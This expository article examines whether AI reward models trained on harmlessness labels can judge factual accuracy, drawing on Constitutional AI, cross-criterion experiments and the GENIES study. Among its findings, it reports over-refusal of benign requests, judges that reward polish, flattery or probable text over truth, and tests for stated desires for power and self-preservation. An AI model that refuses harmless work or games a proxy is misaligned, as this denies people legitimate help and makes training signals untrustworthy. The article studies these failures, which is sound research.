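# Transfer of AI feedback from harmlessness to factual accuracy

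## How AI judges are trained, and what harmlessness and accuracy ask of them

AI feedback means using one language model's judgements to train another. The first model, the judge, reads a question and one or more responses, then scores or ranks the responses. The second model, the policy, learns to write responses that the judge rates highly. The judge's criterion is the quality it judges by, such as harmlessness, helpfulness or factual accuracy (whether what a response says is true).

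The method grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which paid workers do the ranking. In December 2022, researchers at the AI company Anthropic replaced these workers with a language model for one criterion, harmlessness. Their paper, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), described the pipeline that most later work builds on. Developers have since used AI feedback for much more than harmlessness. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on these methods, lists scientific reasoning and factuality among the skills that now improve when a language model grades responses against a checklist written for each prompt. This does not mean that a judge that learned to rank by harmlessness can also rank by factual accuracy. The reason lies in where a judge's criterion comes from.

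### From ranked pairs to a reward model

A reward model is a judge that gives each response a single number. Developers usually make one from an ordinary language model by adding a small layer that turns the model's final internal state into a score. The training data consists of pairs: one prompt, two responses, and a label for the better one. A label of this kind gives no hint of how good either response is, so training needs a rule that connects scores to rankings. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that response a beats response b is then

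P(a beats b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the model to make the observed labels as probable as possible. For a pair in which a has the better label, that means minimising

loss = −log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)).

If the model scores the better response 2 points above the other, the loss on that pair is 0.13. If the better response is 2 points below, the loss is 2.13. The size of the gradient on the scores is proportional to 1 − σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), so pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little effect on it, while pairs it ranks wrongly have a much larger effect.

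Only the difference between scores matters here. Adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt changes no probability, so a score of 3.2 means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, calls a reward model "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device".

The formula also contains no term for harm or truth, so the criterion enters only through the labels. A developer who relabels the same pairs by correctness gets a correctness judge without changing the code. Lambert discusses this case and classes the result as an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model. If the labels do not track some difference between responses, training does not push the scores to track it, and any sensitivity to it has to come from what the language model learned before.

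### From the reward model to the policy

Next the reward model trains the policy. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy's weights towards responses that scored better than average. Left alone, this process tends to drift towards whatever strange text happens to score highest. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, a term that keeps the policy close to the model it started from:

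total reward = r(x, y) − λ · KL(policy ‖ starting model).

The KL divergence is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the policy gives a response and the probability the starting model gave it. It is zero when the two models behave identically. According to Lambert, penalizing this divergence is still the most popular safeguard of its kind in 2026. The penalty can be very light, and Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) thought it might be wholly unnecessary. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an Anthropic paper from eight months before *Constitutional AI*, they set λ to 0.001 and typically saw divergences below 100, which made the penalty worth less than 0.1 points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response with a 0.1-point lead has a 52.5% chance of winning.

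The penalised objective has an exact solution, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) states compactly. The ideal policy gives each response a probability proportional to

(probability under the starting model) × e^(r(y)/τ),

where τ is the weight on the penalty. So the odds between two responses are the starting odds multiplied by e raised to their score gap over τ. Real training runs stop far short of this ideal, but it shows the direction of travel. Where the judge scores two responses equally, the odds between them stay where they were. A judge that is blind to some difference leaves the policy with whatever tendency it already had.

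### Constitutional AI, step by step

Bai and colleagues began *Constitutional AI* with an assistant that earlier RLHF had trained only to be helpful, so it would go along with almost any request. They collected 182,831 prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of these and a language model generated the rest.

The first stage is critique and revision. In the paper's example, a user wants help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app called VeryEasyHack. The researchers then give the model a stock instruction to list how its response was harmful, unethical or illegal, and it replies that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may break the law. They then tell it to rewrite the response, and the new version advises against hacking. The researchers ran this cycle four times per prompt, with a principle drawn at random each time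 from a written set of 16 (the "constitution"). They then fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model on the revisions, mixed with helpful responses to ordinary prompts.

The paper notes that VeryEasyHack is made up. The critique doesn't mention this, which doesn't matter for harmlessness. More generally, the researchers found that critiques from their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still more harmless than the original responses.

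The second stage replaces human harmlessness labels with AI labels. The fine-tuned model writes two responses to each harmful prompt. A separate language model, the feedback model, receives the conversation, one principle for choosing between responses, and the two responses as options (A) and (B). The researchers use the probabilities it gives to the two letters as a soft label, such as 70–30. In a variant, the feedback model first reasons step by step. Its probabilities were then close to 0 or 1, and the policies trained on them gave more extreme responses, so the researchers clamped the labels between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60% label corresponds to a score gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, so clamping limits how far apart any one AI label can push two scores.

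The rest of the pipeline is ordinary RLHF. A reward model learns from the comparisons, and the policy is trained against the reward model. Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistants more harmless than ones trained on human harmlessness labels, but too much training made the assistants give boilerplate responses, such as assuring users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

The AI labels covered harmlessness only. The reward model learned from 182,831 AI-labelled harmlessness comparisons together with 135,296 helpfulness comparisons that people had labelled. Whatever reward there was for accuracy sat mostly in the human part, and it was thin even there. As Bai and colleagues explain in the earlier paper, where they describe how they collected such data, they told workers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect much fact-checking, and workers often preferred responses with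 links that did not work. On the AI side, two of the 16 principles used for ranking contain the word "honest" and none mentions factual accuracy. (Lambert offers "Is the answer truthful?" as an example of a constitutional principle; the 2022 list has nothing so direct.)

The success of Constitutional AI is therefore not evidence for or against AI's ability to judge accuracy. Bai and colleagues suggested an experiment that would provide some evidence, in which researchers generate AI labels along dozens of behavioural axes, train a reward model on each axis, and see which models agree.

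### Kinds of judge and three meanings of transfer

Later work uses several other kinds of judge. *RightDiff* (2026), a paper on training judges, sorts judges into prompted models, reward models that give a single score, and generative reward models, which write out a judgement before choosing. Lambert adds two kinds that learn from correctness labels, mostly for mathematics and similar reasoning.

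| Kind of judge | What it produces | Where its criterion comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge ("LLM-as-a-judge") | A verdict or score in text | Instructions in the prompt |
| Reward model | One number per response | Labels on ranked pairs |
| Generative reward model | Written reasoning, then a verdict | Training on judgements, plus the prompt |
| Outcome reward model | Probability that the final answer is right | Right-or-wrong labels on whole solutions |
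| Process reward model | A score for each reasoning step | Labels on individual steps |

The last column is the one that matters for transfer, a word that people apply to at least three different things.

One is the reuse of a prompted judge. *JudgeStealer* (2026), a study of how outsiders can copy a judge's abilities, points out that such a judge receives its criteria at the moment of use and so can move between tasks, whereas training data fixes the criteria of a reward model. Swap "which response is less harmful?" for "which response is more accurate?" and the same model will have a go at the new job. If it does well, the credit belongs to its general knowledge and its ability to follow instructions. It may never have had a harmlessness label at all. (Most current chat models have had some harmlessness training, so the separation is not perfectly clean.)

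A stricter test takes a reward model trained only on harmlessness labels, freezes it, and runs it on pairs where one response is true and the other false. The model can't be given the new criterion. Its ranking accuracy is the share of pairs on which it gives the higher score to the response labelled better, and this is compared with chance (50%) and with the same language model before harmlessness training. Unless otherwise qualified, "transfer" here means transfer in this stricter sense. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained purely on helpfulness or purely on harmlessness did much worse than chance on the other. They used human labels and did not test factual accuracy, but their result on this related shift shows that we can't assume chance is the worst case.

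People also use "transfer" to mean that the policy itself becomes more or less truthful after harmlessness training. Findings on this conflict. Bai and colleagues reported that RLHF raised their large models' scores on TruthfulQA, an 817-question test of truthfulness, and that the gain grew with model size. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, trained four models of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on Anthropic's public data and saw accuracy on TruthfulQA drop by 25% on average. Most of that drop came from the supervised step, in which the model imitates the preferred responses and no judge takes part, so most of it can't be attributed to a judge. Bai and colleagues had no such step, and their models went up to 52 billion parameters. Either difference could explain the conflicting results.

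Both experiments also mixed helpfulness with harmlessness and relied on human labels, so neither isolates the effect of harmlessness feedback. Even isolating its effect on the policy would not show how accurately the judge ranks answers, because a policy can change for reasons that have little to do with how well its judge tells true from false.

### What each criterion requires of a judge

A judge can often assess harmlessness from the request and the response alone. If someone wants to plan a bank robbery and the response is a plan, the judge needs no other information. Bai and colleagues thought that a policy could probably get a very good harmlessness score on hostile prompts just by learning to recognise them and replying "I can't answer that". Some current criteria explicitly exclude accuracy. Under the harmlessness prompt in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), dangerous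 instructions get a low score "even if accurate or well-written", and a response can score 7 to 9 without being useful. Accuracy appears in the separate helpfulness prompt.

Whether a response is accurate depends on facts outside the text. Two responses can match in length, tone and grammar and differ only in a single digit, so a judge needs knowledge of the subject, or a source to check against, to tell which is right.

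Harmlessness and accuracy overlap in some cases. A response that doubles the safe dose of a drug is harmful because it is false, and a judge cannot catch the harm without knowing the dose. If a developer defined harm broadly enough to include such errors, and had labels from people or models who knew the facts, the developer would be training an accuracy judge for those cases. In other cases, a response can meet one criterion and fail the other, as two invented examples show.

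Suppose a user asks at what temperature water boils at an altitude of 3,000 metres. One response gives about 90 °C, which matches the figure on College Physics Answers, a site with worked solutions to textbook problems. The other gives 100 °C, which is wrong because it is the boiling point at sea level. Neither response is toxic, illegal, biased or unsuitable for children, so the right harmlessness label is a tie. Fourteen of the 16 ranking principles in *Constitutional AI* give a judge no reason to prefer either response, and the two that mention honesty do not clearly help, since an honest person can be mistaken.

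A reward model cannot abstain, however. It scores each response, and the two scores will almost never be exactly equal, so some other feature of the wording determines which is higher. With a penalty weight of 0.001, a gap of 0.01 points would multiply the odds between the two responses by e^10, about 22,000, if training ever reached the ideal solution. A knowledgeable feedback model might lean towards 90 °C even under a harmlessness principle, and its labels could then reflect some of that knowledge. Any resulting gain in accuracy would be transfer in the first sense, because it would come from the feedback model's knowledge rather than the criterion.

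Now suppose the user asks whether an adult can take ibuprofen and paracetamol together for a headache. One response correctly says that most adults can, at the usual dose of each. The other declines to give medical advice and suggests a doctor. Here a judge of harmlessness may favor the refusal over the correct response, because the correct response carries a small risk for the few readers with a stomach ulcer and the refusal appears to carry none.

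How strongly an AI judge favours refusals depends on how its developers wrote the criterion. The crowdworkers who produced Anthropic's early data rewarded evasive responses to harmful prompts. Bai and colleagues wrote *Constitutional AI* partly to undo this. They included principles against preachy or overreactive responses and reported that the new models were virtually never evasive. Yet in 2023 Llama 2, a chat model from Meta, still refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process. Lambert, who recounts the case, warns against blaming the training method alone, since system prompts and data guidelines also contribute. He adds that such refusals have become less common.

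An accuracy judge should not simply mark refusals down, because a refusal is sometimes the better response. One test pair that Bai and colleagues used in the earlier paper is about how American presidential elections work. The better response says that it doesn't have the answer and suggests a web search. The worse one is fluent and detailed but gives the total number of electors as 270 (there are 538; 270 is the number needed to win). Their reward model, trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, strongly preferred the fluent response. A judge that always preferred refusals would have got this pair right and the headache pair wrong, and one that always preferred detailed answers would have done the opposite. To get both right, a judge has to distinguish true detailed answers from false ones.

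## Tests of judges on a criterion they were not trained for

Few researchers have trained a judge on harmlessness alone and then tested it on factual accuracy alone. Researchers more often test such a judge on helpfulness, because Anthropic's public preference data has one part labelled for harmlessness and another for helpfulness. Helpfulness is related to factual accuracy but differs from it, since a fluent wrong answer can win a helpfulness comparison if the labeller doesn't check it. The helpfulness tests still show how far a judge can go wrong outside the criterion it was trained on, which makes the few results on factual accuracy easier to interpret.

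### Harmlessness against helpfulness

Bai and colleagues ran the original experiment on reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They had 42,000 harmlessness comparisons, so they made every training set that size and varied only the mixture, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10 percentage points. The worse-than-chance results mentioned earlier came from the two ends of this range, where the training data covered only one criterion.

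Adding a small share of the missing data recovered most of the lost accuracy, at least in the larger models. Their accuracy, averaged over both criteria, rose steeply from each end of the range and stayed almost flat across the middle. The smaller models improved more gradually and had a more distinct peak. Bai and colleagues suspect that a reward model trained on both criteria first classifies the type of request and then scores accordingly, and that larger models distinguish the two types better.

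"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" also describes an experiment that kept all the data but gave the harmlessness pairs more weight in the loss. Raising the weight from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for the 13-million-parameter model, but by only 1.5% for the 52-billion-parameter model. So larger models learn two criteria together much more easily. But every model in the experiment had plenty of helpfulness labels, so the result doesn't show that a large judge will learn a criterion for which it has no labels.

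A model trained only on harmlessness comparisons or only on helpfulness comparisons can score worse than chance on the other set if it learns a simple rule about compliance and applies it everywhere. The harmlessness comparisons came from people who were trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and in such conversations the response that does less for the user is usually safer. In the helpfulness comparisons, people usually prefer the response that does more.

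More recent results fit this explanation. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small reward models on Anthropic's harmlessness data, its helpfulness data or both. XSTest, one of their tests, includes 250 harmless prompts that contain alarming words, for which the model should prefer an answer to a refusal. The harmlessness-only models preferred the answer 5.8% of the time and the helpfulness-only models 91.4%. On a set of dangerous requests, where refusing is correct, the harmlessness-only models preferred the refusal 95.8% of the time and the helpfulness-only models 0.2%.

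Meta ran a less strict version of the test in 2023, when it built two reward models for Llama 2. It trained the safety model on its own safety comparisons and Anthropic's harmlessness data, but a tenth of the training mixture was helpfulness data. In the table, "clear-cut" pairs are those in which the human labeller called one response "significantly better".

| Test pairs | Safety reward model | Helpfulness reward model |
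|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, all | 56.2% | 63.2% |
| Helpfulness, clear-cut | 64.6% | 80.7% |
| Safety, all | 64.5% | 62.8% |
| Safety, clear-cut | 94.3% | 89.9% |

The safety model beat chance on helpfulness, which Anthropic's harmlessness-only models had failed to do. The added tenth of helpfulness data probably explains much of this, given how steeply Anthropic's curves rose at the ends. The nature of Meta's safety labels may explain some of the rest. In 47% of Meta's safety pairs both responses were safe, so the labeller must have had some other reason to prefer one, and usefulness is an obvious candidate. Even with both advantages, the safety model was 16 points behind on the clear-cut helpfulness pairs, where a competent judge has the least excuse. (The helpfulness model did nearly as well as its sibling on safety, but its training data also included safety comparisons, so this isn't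 a clean test of transfer either.)

Meta's developers also tested GPT-4 on the helpfulness pairs, with no training for the task and only a one-line instruction to choose the best answer. It scored 58.6%, slightly better than the safety model. The developers had over a million comparisons available for reward modeling, but they trained the safety model mostly on safety labels.

Some developers still train separate judges for helpfulness and safety. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports a helpfulness reward model trained on 66,000 ranked pairs and a safety reward model trained on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response individually labeled safe or unsafe.

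### How a judge can score below chance

A judge that has learned nothing relevant to a criterion should get about half the pairs right. To get only 16% right, it must respond to something relevant but rank by it in reverse.

For each test pair, let u be the difference between the two responses on the criterion the judge learned, and v the difference on the criterion being tested. The judge ranks by u and the label follows v, so the judge is right whenever u and v have the same sign. Suppose that across the test pairs u and v are jointly normal with mean zero and correlation ρ. Then

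ranking accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

To see why, we can scale u and v to have variance 1 and write v = ρu + √(1 − ρ²)·w, where w is a standard normal variable independent of u. If we plot u against w, the points scatter evenly in every direction around the origin. The signs of u and v disagree inside two opposite wedges, each with an angle of arccos(ρ). Together the wedges cover arccos(ρ)/π of the circle, so the signs agree with probability 1 − arccos(ρ)/π, which is the formula.

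With no correlation, accuracy is 50%. With ρ = 0.2 it is 56.4%, about what Meta's safety model scored on helpfulness, and with ρ = −0.3 it is 40.3%. These figures are illustrative and do not come from a model fitted to data. Real score differences may not be normally distributed, and the formula assumes that the judge measures its own criterion perfectly. Random noise in the judge's scores would move accuracy closer to 50%, whether it was above or below that level.

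In the formula, ρ depends on the test pairs as well as on the two criteria. Tanwar and Atanasova's harmlessness-only models scored 15.9% on the hard part of AlpacaEval, where a newer chat model's response should beat an older model's. They scored 74.3% on one adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse response may look good but doesn't follow the instruction. Tanwar and Atanasova class both tests as helpfulness, but the formula would put ρ at about −0.88 for the first and +0.69 for the second. The helpfulness-only models showed nearly the opposite pattern, scoring 95.6% on the AlpacaEval part and 23.5% on the LLMBar part.

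The same must hold for factual accuracy. If the test pairs a true answer with a cautious refusal, as in the example about taking ibuprofen with paracetamol, a harmlessness judge is likely to score below chance. If it pairs two equally harmless answers, such as two boiling points for water, the judge should score near 50%. If the false answers are dangerous, as with a doubled drug dose, the judge may score well above chance, provided it has learned the correct dose. A single figure for "transfer to factual accuracy" averages over whatever mix of these cases the test contains.

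### From harmlessness to factual accuracy

Tanwar and Atanasova's experiment also directly tested reward models on a criterion they were not trained for. It used six small language models, three from the GPT-2 family and three from SmolLM2, none larger than 1.7 billion parameters, and each was trained with three random seeds. The single-criterion reward models typically scored between 69% and 75% on held-out comparisons of the kind they had trained on, so they had learned their own criterion reasonably well.

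The test of factual accuracy comes from *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models. The judge sees a question with four responses and has to give the highest score to the accurate one, so chance is 25%. Language models wrote some responses normally and others under an instruction to include subtle factual errors. GPT-4o then sorted the responses into accurate and inaccurate, and *RewardBench 2* kept only the items on which Claude Sonnet 3.7 agreed about the best response, dropping about 30%.

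| Training labels | Accurate response ranked top (chance: 25%) |
|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 32.5% |
| Helpfulness only | 27.7% |
| Both | 27.2% |

The harmlessness-only score is further above chance than luck would explain. With 475 questions, the standard error for a guessing judge is about 2 points, and the harmlessness-only average was above 30% for all six language models. But the score is still poor, since such a judge would pick the accurate response on about one question in three.

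Tanwar and Atanasova think that harmlessness training makes a judge more resistant to responses that look helpful but are misleading. That fits the LLMBar result and would be real, if modest, transfer, but there are reasons to doubt it. They compare the trained models with each other, not with the same language models before training, so we can't tell how much of the 7.5-point margin harmlessness training added. The ranking of the three kinds of training also reverses in the largest model, where harmlessness-only training gave 33.8%, helpfulness-only 35.7% and both together 37.5%. If this reversal holds in larger models, the advantage of harmlessness labels is limited to very small ones. The labels also came from people, so even this test is only indirect evidence about AI feedback.

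A mathematics test from the same experiment shows why no score of this kind should be given much weight. The test has 447 pairs, each with a correct solution written by a person and an incorrect one written by a language model. Harmlessness-only training gave 76% with the medium-sized GPT-2 and 19% with a SmolLM2 of similar size. Training on both criteria gave 94% with the smallest SmolLM2, which has 135 million parameters, and 54% with the largest, which has more than twelve times as many. It is very unlikely that the smallest model was checking the mathematics and the largest wasn't. The judges were probably responding to some difference between how people and language models write solutions, and each happened to favor one or the other.

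A low test score doesn't show that a judge's underlying language model lacks the relevant knowledge. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) illustrates this with a different kind of shift, from scoring complete responses to scoring partial ones. A standard reward model learns to give a meaningful score only at the end of a response. Nikulkov trained one from Llama 3.1 8B, and it ranked 92.6% of pairs correctly at the end but only 51.1% when scoring the first half of each response. Adding a training term that pushes every intermediate score towards the final one raised halfway accuracy to 84.7% with the same labelled pairs. The first halves already contained useful information, but the ordinary loss had not trained the model to reflect it in the score. A harmlessness judge could similarly have factual knowledge that its scores don't reflect.

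Another limitation of the factuality questions is that they mostly test a choice among answers, while a judge in a real training run also has to score refusals. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), a paper on balancing several reward models, policies trained with most of the weight on harmlessness refused questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?", and the reward model trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data rewarded the refusals. A different harmlessness reward model, which was not used in the training, penalised them. The problem did not arise on another dataset whose prompts were actually harmful. As in the headache example, accuracy on a factual question is rewarded only if the judge scores the accurate answer above a refusal.

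In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) tried to reverse the preference about harm in two strong public reward models with 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial advice in which the harmful response was labeled better. The model built on Llama had originally preferred the harmful response in none of 799 test pairs. After training on medical advice, it preferred the harmful response in 86% of pairs from the seven fields it had not trained on, such as law, careers and home repairs. After training on financial advice, it did so in 97%. A small amount of training data from one field can therefore change a judge's preference about harm across a wide range of topics.

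The model's score on the factuality part of *RewardBench 2* fell much less, from 84.4% to 76.7% after the medical training and 77.8% after the financial training. If the model used the same internal mechanism to rank by truth and by harm, reversing one ranking should have severely damaged the other, so the two abilities may be largely separate.

However, the benchmark's own safety score didn't collapse either. It fell by 11.0 points after the medical training and 6.6 after the financial training, and the factuality score also fell by 6.6 in the financial case. Puri and Prakash acknowledge that the models seem to have learned a preference for plausible bad advice rather than for harm in general. We also can't attribute the drop in factuality to the harm labels themselves. The models' scores fell even more on following precise instructions, which has little to do with harm, so narrow retraining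 of any sort may be partly responsible. Some of the harmful responses were also false, so a label that favoured them rewarded falsehood as well as harm. One advises a new employee to skip the employer's pension contributions and pay off a credit card, on the grounds that a month's interest costs more than the contributions are worth in a year. The interest is about $200 a month, and the contributions are worth several thousand dollars a year.

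Their experiment also shows a weakness of ranking accuracy as a measure of transfer. The Llama-based model initially scored sound advice about 37 points above harmful advice on average. In a control run, Puri and Prakash trained it to prefer the politer of two sound medical responses, which should have had nothing to do with harm. It still preferred sound advice in about 90% of pairs, but the average gap shrank to 3 points. On RewardBench 2, the spread of scores shrank by a factor of three to six in every category, including factuality. A policy learns from the size of the gap, so unless developers rescale the scores, a judge can keep nearly all its ranking accuracy on facts while rewarding factual accuracy far less.

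### Where training did carry over

Judges and policies do generalise beyond their training data in other respects. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, kept the criterion fixed and changed the subject matter. In one case they trained a model to summarise Reddit posts and tested it on news articles, with a language model comparing its summaries to reference ones. With one training method, the trained Llama model won 81.1% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 51.1% on news. The untrained model won 45.0% and 16.0%, so training added 36 points on Reddit posts and 35 on news. Without the untrained model's results, the trained model's lower score on news would look like a severe failure to generalise. Results varied with the method, and they concern policies rather than judges, but they show why a test of transfer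 needs an untrained baseline, which the direct test of factual accuracy lacks.

The best evidence for transfer under AI feedback comes from Anthropic. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) asked whether one broad principle could replace many narrow ones. They used the AI labelling method of *Constitutional AI* to train a reward model to discourage five specific traits, including stated desires for power and for self-preservation. They then trained another using only general guidance to prefer whatever is best for humanity. They tested the models on questions with one risky and one harmless answer, such as whether the assistant would endorse a statement about reshaping the world's politics and economy to serve its own goals.

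The broad reward model was almost as good at discouraging the specific traits as the one trained on them. It was also better at detecting conventional harm than a reward model trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. This ability depended heavily on scale and appeared rather suddenly in the larger models. The result is a substantial success, but the broad criterion already contained the narrow ones. Seeking power, for example, is fairly clearly not best for humanity, so the labelling model only had to make that connection. Transfer was weaker when neither criterion contained the other. Reward models trained on the ordinary constitution's harmlessness labels did significantly worse on these traits than the model trained for them, even though the traits are also safety concerns.

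A labelling model might well count factual accuracy as part of "best for humanity" when it can see that an answer is false. Kundu and colleagues report that the broad reward model performed competitively on a combined measure of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but that measure can't show how well it judged accuracy alone. *RewardAnything* (2025) describes a design better suited to the general question of whether judges can apply criteria they were not trained for. Its judge reads the principle along with the responses, trains on 150 written principles and is then tested on 50 different ones. Success would show that a judge can apply a new criterion when told what it is, which is the reuse of a prompted judge rather than transfer in the strict sense.

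Adding a new criterion with its own labels looks easy by comparison. Bai and colleagues mixed their helpfulness and harmlessness data with human comparisons of summaries, and the large reward models did as well on each kind of data as models that specialised in it. They concluded that the clash between helpfulness and harmlessness is unusual, and that most skills can be combined with both. This is evidence that the criteria are compatible, but it does not test transfer, because the mixture contained summarisation labels. The result is still encouraging for a developer who has reliable accuracy labels.

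TruthfulQA scores rose after training on both criteria. Bai and colleagues tentatively attribute this to what they had told their labellers about honesty. If they are right, the gain came from labellers judging partly on honesty and owes little to harmlessness. They did not expect RLHF to be the best approach to honesty. After training, the large models also improved on the other standard tests of knowledge and language except TriviaQA, which is the closest of them to a plain test of factual recall.

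The reward model used to train those policies, which was itself trained on both criteria, scored 86% on a separate set of comparisons covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, well above a reported human average of 75%. It showed a related weakness on the three pairs it got confidently wrong, one of which was the question about American presidential elections. In each, it preferred a polished but misleading answer to an honest, unhelpful one.

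## What a judge learns in place of the criterion

Labels on ranked pairs rarely single out one criterion. In harmlessness data the better response is often a refusal, and it may also be shorter, more polite or closer to phrases that are common on the internet. A judge that ranks by any one of these features can get most of the training pairs right, so the labels do little to steer it toward the criterion its developers intended. Researchers call this underspecification. Judges that rely on different features give different rankings only on new data, for instance when a blunt true answer is compared with a polite false one. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) lists keywords, flattery and length among the features that reward models have rewarded regardless of quality.

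A reward model can learn to favor polish over truth from correctly labeled pairs. Suppose its score is w₁ × truth + w₂ × polish, and in every training pair the better response leads by 1 unit on truth and 3 units on polish. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the total gap, w₁ + 3w₂, so the labels can be fit equally well with all the weight on truth, all of it on polish, or any mixture. Gradient descent from zero changes each weight in proportion to its feature's gap, so w₂ is always three times w₁. In a new pair where the true response leads by 1 on truth but trails by 3 on polish, its lead in score is w₁ − 3w₂ = −8w₁. The model therefore scores the false response higher, despite having ranked every training pair correctly.

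One remedy is to train on pairs of responses that tie in quality but differ in the unwanted feature. In the calculation, a tie between two equally true responses with different polish pushes w₂ towards zero. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) develops a way to choose the ties that most reduce reliance on the unwanted feature. But developers have to know which feature to worry about.

The experiments below used labels for instruction-following, general quality or correctness. None trained a judge on harmlessness alone and tested it on factual accuracy, so they provide evidence about how judges learn but do not directly test this transfer.

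### The GENIES experiments

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) studied whether a judge trained on tasks that people can check would also work on tasks that they can't. Because nobody can score the second kind, they used pairs of checkable tasks as stand-ins. They built 69 of these pairs, called "distribution shifts", each with one dataset for training and another for testing. The criterion was always whether a response followed the instruction. Most of the results come from reward models that they made by training Meta's language model LLaMA-30B on about 650 examples at a time.

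A low score on a new task could mean that the language model lacks the necessary knowledge, which is a separate cause of failure. To set this aside, Clymer and colleagues defined

elicitation = (accuracy after training on source data) / (accuracy attainable with target data).

Elicitation is a judge's accuracy divided by the attainable accuracy, which was estimated by training on up to 650 examples of the target task itself. After training on Python programming problems, the judge ranked answers to US history questions with 84% accuracy. Its elicitation was 87%, which puts the attainable accuracy at about 97%. Elicitation can make a judge look better than it is, since random guessing would score about 52% here. Differential elicitation therefore subtracts the untrained language model's accuracy from the judge's before dividing. The untrained model picks the response to which it assigns the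 higher average log probability per token.

The Python result looks like evidence that the judge had learned what following an instruction means. Clymer and colleagues tested this with probing datasets, in which a judge that relied on a likely substitute for instruction-following would rank the answers wrongly. Some questions offer the model a reward for disobeying, such as $100 for answering in capitals after an instruction not to. Others come from TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions.

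| Training data | Test | Trained judge | Untrained model | Attainable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python problems | TruthfulQA | 58.8% | 40.7% | 93.9% |
| Python problems | Science questions that ask for a wrong answer | 42.4% | 18.4% | 95.2% |
| Mathematics | Offers of a reward for disobeying | 45.6% | 48.3% | 91.9% |
| Pattern puzzles | Trick questions that people often get wrong | 13.2% | 36.8% | 100% |
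| Pattern puzzles | Flattery of the user | 94.4% | 51.6% | 96.8% |

The TruthfulQA row is the closest thing here to a test of factual accuracy. The untrained model scored below chance, as expected if misconceptions are common in the text it learned from. Training on Python raised its accuracy by 18 points, which is transfer from labels that had nothing to do with general knowledge. But the judge still scored 35 points below what the same language model reached with labels for the task, so the Python labels failed to bring out much of the ability the model already had.

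In the science row, the instruction asked for a wrong answer, so the judge should have preferred it, but it chose the accurate answer 58% of the time. That error would be useful to a developer who wanted a judge of factual accuracy. The judge was trained on labels named "instruction-following", but it learned a blend of habits that usually agree with that criterion.

One of these habits seems to be a preference for more probable text. Over all the test examples, the trained judge agreed with the rule "prefer the more probable response" 70% of the time, while its accuracy averaged 66%, so the rule described its behaviour better than the criterion did. Across datasets, the judge's accuracy correlated with the rule's accuracy (0.7) but almost not at all with the attainable accuracy.

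It is less clear why judges favor probable text. A reward model has no built-in preference for it, because the model's final layer starts out random and training on reversed labels would reverse its preferences. Clymer and colleagues found only limited support for the obvious explanation, that the judge learned the rule as a shortcut. The more probable response was the better one in 78% of the training pairs for ordinary shifts and 67% for the probing ones, but judges' reliance on the rule correlated only weakly (0.2) with how well it had worked in training. When they trained judges on datasets where the rule was usually wrong, the judges' resemblance to the rule disappeared but did not reverse. They suggest instead that training picks up features that are prominent in pretraining text, such as a helpful or agreeable persona, though they call their evidence for this weak. The idea fits the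 calculation above, where the feature with the larger gap took most of the weight.

Larger models did better on ordinary shifts, where they improved faster with size than the untrained models did. On the probing shifts, they did no better on average. Larger models' mistakes also overlapped more with the untrained model's, which is the opposite of what one would hope. The models had only 3 to 30 billion parameters and were all far behind current ones, so the trend may not hold today.

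Clymer and colleagues then tried seven training methods on the 15 hardest shifts. The best was mass mean shift, which doesn't change the language model's weights. It averages the model's internal activations over the better responses, subtracts the average over the worse ones, and ranks the responses in new pairs by how closely their activations align with the difference. Its differential elicitation averaged 12%, compared with 4% for ordinary fine-tuning and a ceiling of 48%. On 6 of the 15 shifts, the method performed near or below chance.

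More than half of mass mean shift's lead over ordinary fine-tuning came from a single shift, in which the better response was always shorter in training and always longer in testing. On that shift, ordinary fine-tuning scored 0% on differential elicitation, a coin flip 52% and mass mean shift 63%. Mass mean shift therefore gained most where it did slightly better than guessing and fine-tuning did far worse. On TruthfulQA, ordinary fine-tuning did better, scoring 25% against 15% for mass mean shift. No method in the study dependably produces a judge of factual accuracy from labels for something else.

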